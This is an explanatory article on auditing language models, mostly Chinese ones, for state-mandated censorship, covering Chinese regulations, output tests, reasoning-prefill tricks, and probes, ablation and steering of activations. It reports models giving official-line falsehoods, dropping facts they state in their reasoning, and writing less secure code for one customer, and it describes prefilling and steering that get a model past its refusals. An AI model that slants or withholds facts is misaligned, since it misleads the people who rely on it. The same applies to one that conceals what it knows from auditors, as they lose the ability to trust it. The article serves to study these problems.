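# Auditing language models for state-mandated censorship through their internal representations

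## How state censorship gets into a language model

A large language model answers questions and writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies have built such models into chatbots, search engines and office software, and people ask them about history and politics. Some governments have rules about what the models may answer. An auditor can test whether those rules have shaped a particular model by questioning it and grading the replies. More recently, researchers have also begun to examine the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and writing a reply.

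*How Alignment Routes* (2026) sorts models' replies into four groups. A model asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 can refuse to answer. It can evade, by changing the subject or talking about China's development since. It can give an official-line answer, which fluently repeats a government's account as fact, for instance that the authorities preserved stability by taking firm action against a disturbance. Or it can give a factual answer, saying that the Chinese government sent troops against civilian protesters in Beijing that June and that the soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. In the paper's counts, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen but only one of eight about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. It refused none in the other thirteen political categories, where it gave official-line, factual or evasive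 answers.

Models also differ from one another. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked four models about Tiananmen in Chinese. One produced party propaganda, one gave facts, one deflected and one made things up. It is hard to tell whether the invented answer reflects censorship, because small models invent things on many subjects and this one may have lacked the facts.

State-mandated censorship is a refusal, evasion, omission, falsehood or slant in a model's answers that exists because a government's rules require or reward it. Even a mostly factual account of an event can qualify if it leaves out the deaths. A model may also decline a political question because its maker dislikes controversy, or repeat a government's account because that account fills the Chinese-language web. Telling these cases apart from mandated censorship takes separate evidence. Censorship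 can also appear in answers to questions that aren't political. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (CEIAS, 2026) reports that a newer Qwen model, when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, clarified that "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" before discussing the food.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers start with pretraining, in which they adjust the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. These adjustments change the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that together determine what it will write. Most of a model's information about 1989 comes from this stage.

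A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse. The developer trains the model to imitate example answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Companies use this procedure to make models refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and it can also make them refuse questions about the Communist Party.

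The last stage is deployment, when the company runs the weights on its servers with additions such as web search, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and programs that screen the text going in and out. Some companies also publish the weights, so outsiders can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and inspect their internals.

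### Layers, activations and directions

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list. An activation is the list at a given layer for a given token, and in Qwen3-8B it has 4,096 entries. A single entry rarely means much on its own, so researchers look for a direction, a vector in the space of activations that represents a concept or a behaviour.

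To find a direction for political sensitivity, Frank ran 24 sensitive prompts through a model along with 24 matched controls, which were questions of the same form about another country or a non-political subject. He averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other.

If activations had only two entries, the sensitive prompts might average (4, 5) and the controls (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new question produces the activation h = (2, 6), multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding the results shows how far h reaches along v: 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. On the same scale, the sensitive prompts average 6.4 and the controls 1.4, so the new question looks like a sensitive one.

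Ablation removes the component of h = (2, 6) that lies along the direction v. That component is 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), and subtracting it leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has a score of zero along v. Steering adds a multiple of v while the model generates text. Adding 5v turns (2, 6) into (5, 10) and raises the score from 6 to 11. After either change, the researcher reads the model's reply to see how it differs.

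Frank writes ablation with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

With α = 1, the formula only removes the component. Frank's tests on Qwen3-8B used strengths from 2 to 20. At 2, the score in the example flips from 6 to −6, and at 8 it falls to −42. Ablation at these strengths therefore goes beyond removal and pushes the activation far to the opposite side.

Frank also separates three things an audit might measure. Detection is whether the activations represent the topic. Routing is the learned step that determines how the model answers once it has detected the topic. Output is the reply itself. He infers routing from the effects of his interventions and does not claim to have found it in any one part of the network.

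### What the Chinese rules require

The basic text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits "fake and harmful information" and content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The article doesn't mention Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or any specific event, so companies have to work out which questions these prohibitions cover.

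Other articles affect how a model is trained. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, remove it, report it and correct the fault through measures such as "model optimization training". Article 7 calls for providers to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is in some tension with Article 4. Article 17 also requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

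Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface (API) as a service, but no article mentions publishing weights for download. The Measures therefore do not obviously bind a company that only posts a model's weights for foreign developers. But most large Chinese developers also serve the home market, and presumably have little reason to pay for a second, uncensored version.

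The detailed requirements are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 safety risks, eight of them classed as violations of core socialist values. Providers must sample each data source before collecting from it, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also filter all training data. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. A note in the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so on paper the model itself must produce acceptable text, and a company cannot pass by placing a strict filter in front of an unrestrained model.

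An appendix on testing calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the provider updates monthly. It also calls for two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. A model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the sampled must-refuse questions and no more than 5 percent of the sampled must-answer ones. The must-answer bank has to cover China's system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". On those subjects a refusal counts against the model, and a critical answer may count as harming the national image. The safest reply is a fluent one that follows the official account, so the rules can reward a slant without spelling it out.

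It is less certain how strictly the authorities apply these numbers. The standard's February 2024 predecessor, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET, had the keyword library and question banks in its main text, while the current version puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". In a preface to its English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the competition in the Chinese industry. CEIAS regards the standards as more than advice because providers must submit the 2,000-question test set to get approval for a public launch. The standard's introduction partly supports this reading, since it lists filing and registration among its purposes.

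The register of approved services has grown fast. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 services at the end of 2024, plus 105 applications that call an already filed model through an API or similar route. CEIAS reports 611 services and 306 applications for November 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 services and 435 applications by the end of that year. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 services and 955 applications as of 31 October 2026.

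The regulator also acts against products already on the market. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits and Tree, the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million items of illegal information. These figures cover abuses in general, so they don't measure political censorship.

### Training data, weights and filters

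A company can comply with these rules by changing the training data, adjusting the model's weights in post-training, or changing the software around the model.

Removing a subject from the training data would be the most thorough method, but it appears to be very hard. *Refusal Steering* (2025) tested an open-weight Qwen model with 80 billion parameters that refused 92 percent of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. When steered away from refusing, the model gave answers that drew on substantial knowledge of those topics and several points of view. This shows that the material survived in the weights, but not how reliable it is, because the study measured refusals and did not check the answers for accuracy.

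Questioning the same model in two settings can help separate the effects of its weights from those of filters. In 2024, Yu's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* compared Chinese models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with the versions on Chinese platforms. DeepSeek's answers favoured the government in both places, which points to training. Alibaba's model defended the mocking of national leaders as free speech on Hugging Face, but on a Chinese platform it said the answer depended on the type of regime. A filter, an altered version or chance could explain that difference, since the same model sometimes reversed itself when Yu repeated a prompt.

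Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues provide much firmer evidence on filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In March 2025, they put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five Chinese services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. An automated browser typed the questions, and the researchers decrypted the traffic between browser and server to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

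They found blocking at three stages. At the input stage, the service rejects the question before the model writes anything. At the search stage, the service stops after deciding to search the web or after receiving the results. At the output stage, the answer starts to appear, then an error message replaces it. When asked in English who the leader of China is, Qwen's server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content security warning. The table gives the number of questions each service blocked at least once in five runs.

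| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input in every run. Output blocking depended on what the model wrote, and only 29 of the 349 questions blocked at the output were blocked there in all five runs. Excluding questions blocked at the input, DeepSeek's answers got through 22 percent of the time when the service had completed a search and 88 percent of the time when it had not searched. However, DeepSeek decided when to search and may have done so more often on sensitive subjects.

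Some refusals in the traffic came from the models rather than the filters. These were complete, ordinary replies, such as DeepSeek's stock sentence that it could not answer the question, which Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 times. On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in three out of five runs. Answers that followed the official line were also inconsistent. Asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang lost his post, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited his dismissal and the reports of an affair in the other four. Ablove and colleagues conclude that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls, which would explain why the services also keep conventional filters. The services have changed their models since then, so the rates in the table describe March 2025 only.

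### What lies beyond the reach of internal evidence

Internal evidence comes from a model's activations or weights, so it cannot reveal a filter, which changes neither. When asked in Chinese about Tiananmen Square in 1989, four of the five services blocked the question before it reached the model, so those blocks don't show how the model would have answered. An output filter acts after the model has generated its answer. To a user, filtering and a refusal by the model can look the same. DeepSeek's website gives no warning when it blocks an input, and Ablove and colleagues had to examine the network traffic to distinguish the block from a refusal.

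System prompts and search results are part of the model's input, so they alter its activations, but an auditor can reproduce the effect only with the same text. Anyone who reaches a Chinese model through an intermediary faces the same difficulty. CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various hosting companies, and warns that those hosts may add their own system prompts or run altered versions of the model.

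Gaps in the training data limit an audit in a different way. As *Refusal Steering* acknowledges, steering can only bring out what the model has already encoded. If an auditor finds no trace of an event in the weights, a censor may have removed it from the training data, or it may rarely have appeared there to begin with.

A downloaded model includes whatever post-training put into it but not the company's filters, so inspecting its weights can miss much of the censorship a user in China encounters. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can study only the model's answers.

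## What testing a model's answers finds and misses

Most audits of censorship are output tests, which use only the text a model produces. They work on any model that outsiders can query, even if the company hasn't published its weights. People or another model can grade the replies. The results depend a good deal on the questions, the language they are in, and what the grader counts as censorship.

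### Refusals, errors and slanted answers

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models developed in China and models developed elsewhere 145 political questions in both Chinese and English. The models from China refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. According to Frank's summary of the paper, refusal rates across the nine models ranged from 10 to 60 percent.

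Thirty of the questions were about less sensitive topics, such as regulations and historical events that people in China may discuss openly, or on which the government has publicised its own account. Pan and Xu checked these topics by searching for them on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on these questions. Censorship is a likely cause, because the gap should have been about the same on both sets of questions if the Chinese models were just weaker or built for customers with other interests. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proven this, because they compared existing models at a single point in time and could not observe how regulation had changed any of them.

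In October 2026, Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a modified version of Qwen, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in Chinese. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an AI grader marked the answers to 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions (87 percent) as censored. Interpretic did not name the grader or say whether a person had checked any of its decisions.

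The German company Aleph Alpha used a larger set of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship, and published the results in September 2026. Its grading system sorted each reply by whether the model gave a balanced explanation, repeated the party's position, evaded the question or refused. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

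For comparison, Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 70 percent. Claude's American developer has no obvious reason to follow Chinese content rules, so an answer can fail this standard without being censored. The differences between models are therefore more informative than any single score. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and competes with the Chinese developers, so it benefits from finding a large difference, but it published its method and sample answers so that others can check the grading.

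In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions in five languages and scored the replies from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). A reply counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably by liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. Such a reply may contain no falsehood and omit nothing important, so the score measures political lean, which is broader than censorship.

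Refusals are hard to place on this scale, so Ozerov's charts let the reader count them as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. The choice matters most for models that often refuse political questions, such as DeepSeek's latest. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. But when Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives.

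CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported on 2 October that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The research may be by Hirundo, a security company that published a test of Qwen the same month, but only the date and the model link the two. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* that Hirundo's main result was that 89.8 percent of the answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were censored or followed the party line. Hirundo wrote the 500 questions itself and publishes modified models that score much lower. On the same questions, Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the same family, scored 46.6 percent. Because the measure combines censorship, bias and propaganda, a reader can't tell from the percentage how many answers were refusals.

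### Tests that read the model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. When users can read this text, an auditor can compare it with the answer.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. It found that DeepSeek often included sensitive material in its reasoning but dropped or reworded it in the answer. Some omission is expected, because an answer is normally shorter than the reasoning before it, but the choice of subjects is better evidence of censorship. DeepSeek suppressed references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. It also occasionally strengthened language that matched state propaganda.

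DeepSeek R1 normally responds to a question about what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests with a stock refusal and an offer to talk about mathematics or coding. In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) supplied the first few words of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. The model then described the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law, the use of military force and a large number of casualties. So the refusal did not come from a lack of information, although someone would still have to check the details of the account.

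Given a different opening, R1 listed subjects it was supposed to avoid. The English list included Falun Gong and independence for Tibet, Taiwan and Xinjiang. The Chinese list was much more general and covered any misconduct by the Chinese government or the Communist Party. An auditor could use such lists to find restrictions nobody had thought to test. In a later preprint, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and his colleagues automated this search.

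However, the lists need checking, because the researchers' opening words implied that forbidden subjects existed, and R1 may have composed a plausible list from web text about Chinese censorship. Rager and Bau say they do not fully understand how the lists relate to the model's behaviour. One check would be to ask the model ordinary questions about each listed subject, along with matched controls, and see which ones it refuses.

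This text is output, although papers often call it a model's "internal" reasoning. The model generates it one token at a time, as it does the answer, and post-training affects both. According to Rager and Bau, R1 typically avoids forbidden topics in its reasoning as well. A developer could also train a model to follow the official line in its reasoning from the start, and comparing the reasoning with the answer would then reveal no discrepancy. Rager and Bau acknowledge a related risk in publishing their method, since developers might train against it without removing the underlying behaviour.

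If a fact appears in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, the model was able to produce it, but a fact that appears in neither may still be stored in the model.

### Fewer refusals, more official-line answers

Many audits count only refusals, and Frank's tests show how badly that can mislead. He wrote 32 prompts on eight subjects that are sensitive in China, at four levels of sharpness from neutral to provocative. Each had a matched control about another country. The control for a prompt about Tiananmen, for instance, was about Kent State University, where American National Guardsmen shot student protesters in 1970. For the tests in Chinese, he used 16 prompts, covering only the two sharpest levels.

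An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure propaganda that denies established facts). Frank recorded refusals separately, so the average official-line score in the table excludes them.

| Model | Refusals in English | Refusals in Chinese | Official-line score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
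| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |

Alibaba released the Qwen models in September 2024, April 2025 and February 2026. Over these three generations, the refusal rate in Chinese went from 6 to 25 to 0 percent, while the official-line score rose from 4.33 to 5.00. An auditor would rate Qwen3.5 the least censored of the three by counting refusals but the most censored by reading the answers. Every model's official-line score was about 1 on the matched controls.

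Each percentage is based on only 16 prompts, so the fall from 25 percent to zero comes from four prompts. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies were short scripted statements that Gemini rated as similar to refusals. The models differ in size, and Frank considers the trend only suggestive.

Qwen2.5 rarely refused to begin with, so the claim that official-line answers have replaced refusals also needs some qualification. It answered 15 of the 16 prompts, with an average score of 4.33. Human reviewers classed 94 percent of a set of 32 Chinese-language replies from the model as propaganda and 3 percent as accurate, though a reply could fall into more than one category. Counting refusals would already have missed most of the censorship in 2024. DeepSeek's recent models also show that not all Chinese developers have moved away from refusing.

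### The effect of language and setting

Six of the eight models in the table changed their behaviour when Frank switched from English to Chinese. GLM-Z1, also from Zhipu, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, although its English answers show that it had the information. An English-only audit would have missed these refusals.

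Since the Chinese prompts were all sharply worded, the comparison partly mixes language with tone. Tone could account for some of the increase in Qwen3-8B's refusals, from 12.5 to 25 percent. This objection is weaker for GLM-Z1, which refused no English prompts at any level. The exact rates are also a little uncertain, since another count in the paper includes one more Chinese refusal each for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini.

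Phi-4-mini comes from Microsoft, so a change in answers between languages is not enough to show that Chinese regulation is the cause. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that 15 of 17 models took measurably different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English. The problems were most severe in Chinese models, some of which refused to answer or repeated the party's account. Pan and Xu also found that every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

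Adding other languages can help. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that SpeechMap, a public research project, tested Qwen3 in May 2025 and found that censorship was most thorough in Chinese, present in English, and only occasional in Finnish. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers were also slightly more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

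Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to guess what sort of answer the user expects. To test this, he added a system prompt telling the model that it worked for a company in a particular country. Models were generally less favourable to China when told that the company was in the United States. This supports his explanation, but it also means that an auditor may get a different result from the same model by changing one sentence in the system prompt, which the user never sees.

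When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, the results also changed, sometimes substantially, and models more often reasoned about what the test expected of them. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced both refusals and endorsements of official positions. A company therefore can't safely use a chatbot test to judge a model it plans to use as an agent, or an agent test to judge one it plans to use as a chatbot.

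### Small samples and unreliable judges

Frank also compared 46 models from 28 developers. For each model, he took the share of sensitive prompts it censored and subtracted the share of matched controls it censored. A positive gap means that the model censored the prompts on Chinese subjects more often than the controls.

His first version used eight prompts of each kind and suggested that such gaps were widespread. With 32 of each, most of the gaps disappeared. The gap for Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot, fell from 88 percentage points to 9. A version of DeepSeek V3 fell from 75 to −3, and MiniMax from 61 to 0. Baidu's ERNIE moved in the other direction, from −50 to 74.

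Chance in picking the prompts can hardly explain a change as large as Kimi's, although Frank attributes the swings to noise and a single reply out of eight does move the result by 12.5 points. If the model censored about 9 percent of sensitive prompts and none of the controls, a random set of eight would produce a gap of 88 points less than once in a million tries. The first eight prompts were probably unrepresentative, or the replies, the hosting service or the grading changed between the two runs. Using more prompts helps make the set representative, but addressing the other possible causes requires repeated runs under fixed conditions.

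Of the 38 models with usable data in the larger comparison, 29 had gaps within 10 points of zero. Only four exceeded 20 points: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may explain its result, but he did not test this. The figure for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the same model refused 12.5 percent of the English prompts. A broader definition of censorship or a different host might explain the difference.

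These gaps are also weak evidence of whether a model repeats the official line, because it can do so without appearing restrictive. The test used English prompts, so a gap near zero does not show that a model is uncensored in Chinese.

Grading is the other large source of error. Frank had a person and several AI models classify the same 96 replies, two thirds of them from models whose activations he had altered. The person classified 16 percent of the replies as evasive in the party's favour, compared with 32 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 percent for Gemini.

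Gemini applied the label to 43 replies, and the person agreed in only 14 cases. Of the other 29, the person judged about half to be partly factual and about a fifth to be accurate. The judges did much better when they only had to decide whether a model had refused, made things up or done neither, agreeing with the person almost 90 percent of the time. They nearly always agreed about Tiananmen but often disagreed about the Uyghurs.

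Gemini also produced the official-line scores for Qwen. Its scores of about 1 on the matched controls show that it did not rate every answer as propaganda, but it may still have scored answers about China too harshly. Frank did not check the perfect score of 5.00 against human grades. If an AI judge inflates every model's score equally, it will still rank the models correctly. But it may be harsher on models that give vague or half-factual answers, which would make the ranking unreliable too.

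Choosing a different judge can be difficult because some models refuse to grade political answers. In Frank's trial of 20 possible judges, one generation of a developer's models agreed to grade, the next refused, and the one after that agreed.

### What better output tests can catch

Anyone who knows the subject can recognize an answer that repeats the official line. Frank's evidence about the three Qwen generations came entirely from their answers, so it supports grading the content of replies but does not show that an auditor has to look inside the model.

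People can do this grading fairly consistently, though less so for evasion. Two reviewers independently classified 128 Chinese-language replies from four of Frank's models. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was 1.0 for refusals, 0.79 for propaganda, 0.68 for accuracy and 0.40 for evasion. An auditor could leave the clear cases to an AI judge and have people review a sample of the rest, especially replies the judge calls evasive.

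Matched controls can expose a slant that is hard to see in a single reply. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, applied them to small models that only rate requests, so that other software can allow or block them. Hirundo compared the ratings in 496 pairs of requests, each matching a request about China with a similar one about another place. Perplexity's model, which is built on Qwen, rated the requests about China as more worthy of restriction by 16 points on a 100-point scale. The difference was −0.2 for an OpenAI model and 5.1 for one from Google. Hirundo publishes patches for the Qwen-based models, so it has a commercial reason to highlight the problem, but anyone with access to the models could run the same kind of comparison.

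Luria describes how Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder by asking it to build the same web service many times, changing only the named customer, and then attacking the finished programs. This method does not need a judge of political language. The attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those written for a Chinese one. The study concerns security rather than censorship, and Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anyone introduced the difference deliberately. The result may also not be typical, because Hirundo chose the task that had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks.

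Broader question sets can reach subjects that an auditor would not have listed as sensitive. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* generates questions from a full copy of Wikipedia. Questions about other countries are useful too. CEIAS found that on politically sensitive topics abroad, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four. In Jarvis AI's account of the Aleph Alpha test, Qwen 3.6 began a fairly balanced answer about censorship in the United States but ended by defending China's approach to the internet, which a grader who read only the opening would have missed.

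Official wording can turn up in routine work as well. Ozerov gave models tasks that were only loosely political, and some, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An auditor can look for this by asking models to write ordinary documents and checking the terms they use.

Tracing a slant to its source is harder. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 percent of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model, and attributed it to training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Jarvis AI reports that those examples made up roughly 3,500 of 9.3 million records, or about one in 2,700. The explanation is possible if few other records dealt with Chinese politics, but the answers alone cannot confirm it. That would require retraining the model without those examples and testing it again.

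Answers are also poor evidence of what a model doesn't know. A model that gives no death toll for 1989 may be withholding the figure or may never have learned it. An auditor can try another language, as with GLM-Z1, or supply the opening of the model's reasoning, as with R1. If any attempt produces the figure, the model had learned it, but if they all fail, either explanation could still be right.

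## Whether the model recognises a sensitive topic: linear probes

If a model censors questions about Tiananmen but answers similar ones about Kent State, its activations must differ between the two. Researchers look for such differences with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a property of the input from the activations. They run labelled prompts through the model, record each prompt's activation vector at one layer (usually at the last token), and fit one weight for each entry in the vector, without changing the model. To classify a new prompt, the probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results, and labels the prompt "sensitive" if the total is positive or "not sensitive" if it is negative.

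Frank computes the probe's weights with a standard method called ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table of activations with one row per prompt and one column per entry, so for Qwen3-8B it has 48 rows and 4,096 columns. Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The list y holds the labels, for instance +1 for a sensitive prompt and −1 for a control, and w holds the 4,096 weights. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula minimises the sum of the squared errors on the labels plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a positive number that keeps the weights small. Without this penalty, infinitely many combinations of the 4,096 weights would fit the 48 labels equally well.

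### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

Frank's probes correctly classified all 48 of their training prompts in every model, but a probe with so many weights is almost certain to do so.

Suppose there are only three prompts, with the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If their labels are +1, −1 and +1, and λ is 1, the formula gives w = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The three prompts then score 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the probe classifies them all correctly. It could do this for any of the eight possible ways to label them, because each prompt has its own weight.

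A linear probe on Qwen3-8B has about 85 weights for every prompt. Half of the 48 prompts can be labelled "sensitive" in about 32 trillion ways. Unless some of the activations are redundant, some set of weights separates the two groups perfectly for every one of these labellings.

Frank confirmed this with two controls. He trained a probe to tell prompts about food from prompts about technology, and it also scored 100 percent. He then shuffled the labels at random, so that the prompts in each group had nothing in common except their label, and the probes still scored 100 percent. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for political sensitivity, any more than it shows that the model has one for food.

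The idea of such controls goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). A probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on the information in the model's representations. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang also trained each probe on a control task with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On Frank's training prompts, accuracy was 100% on both tasks, so selectivity is 0.

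Hewitt and Liang also found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer a simple probe, but Frank showed by shuffling the labels that even a linear probe can memorise them all when there are few prompts.

### Testing the probe on a new topic

A better test is to run the probe on a topic it was not trained on. Frank's 48 prompts covered six political topics. He trained the probe on five of them, with their controls, and tested it on the prompts for the sixth. He did this six times, leaving out a different topic each time, and averaged the scores. A probe that has only memorised its training prompts should score no better than chance.

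Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, which is 50 percent for two groups of equal size. The political probes scored between 93.8 and 100 percent across eight models, each at its best layer. Their selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore about 44 to 50 points, compared with zero on the training prompts.

These percentages are less precise than they look because the held-out groups are small. Frank gives their sizes as 2 to 8, which add up to 24, so he was presumably counting pairs. Each group would then contain only 4 to 16 prompts. One mistake in the smallest group would lower that topic's score by 25 points. One mistake in a group of 16 would produce the 99.0 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, since that group would score 93.75 percent, the other five would score 100, and the average would be 98.96.

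Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the results, which biases the scores upward. Over a set of layers he had fixed in advance, Phi-4-mini scored 83.3 percent. That is still far better than guessing, so the probe learned something that carries over between topics. But the auditor can't conclude much from a difference of a few points between two models. Choosing the layer on some topics and testing it on others would give a fairer figure.

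It is less clear what the probe learned, because only the sensitive prompts concern China. A probe that detected only whether a prompt was about China could pass all of these tests.

*How Alignment Routes* reports that the same keyword received different scores at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B depending on how the question was framed. This is some evidence that the signal was not just a response to a name. It could still reflect a mixture of whether a question is about China and whether it criticises a government. To separate these, an auditor would need harmless questions about China, such as its rivers or cooking, and critical political questions about other countries.

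Researchers in other areas have built controls for this kind of shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by learning position alone. The researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The probes trained on the real labels did better in all 50 cases. A censorship audit could use the same control by shuffling labels among questions about the same country.

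### Recognition without censorship

The probe for Phi-4-mini did about as well as those for the Chinese models. *How Alignment Routes* compares the probe scores of four models with human reviewers' classifications of the models' replies in Chinese. The scores ranged from 93.8 to 99.0 percent, but the replies differed widely between models.

| Model | Official-line | Accurate | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
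| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 78% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 9% | 34% | 59% |

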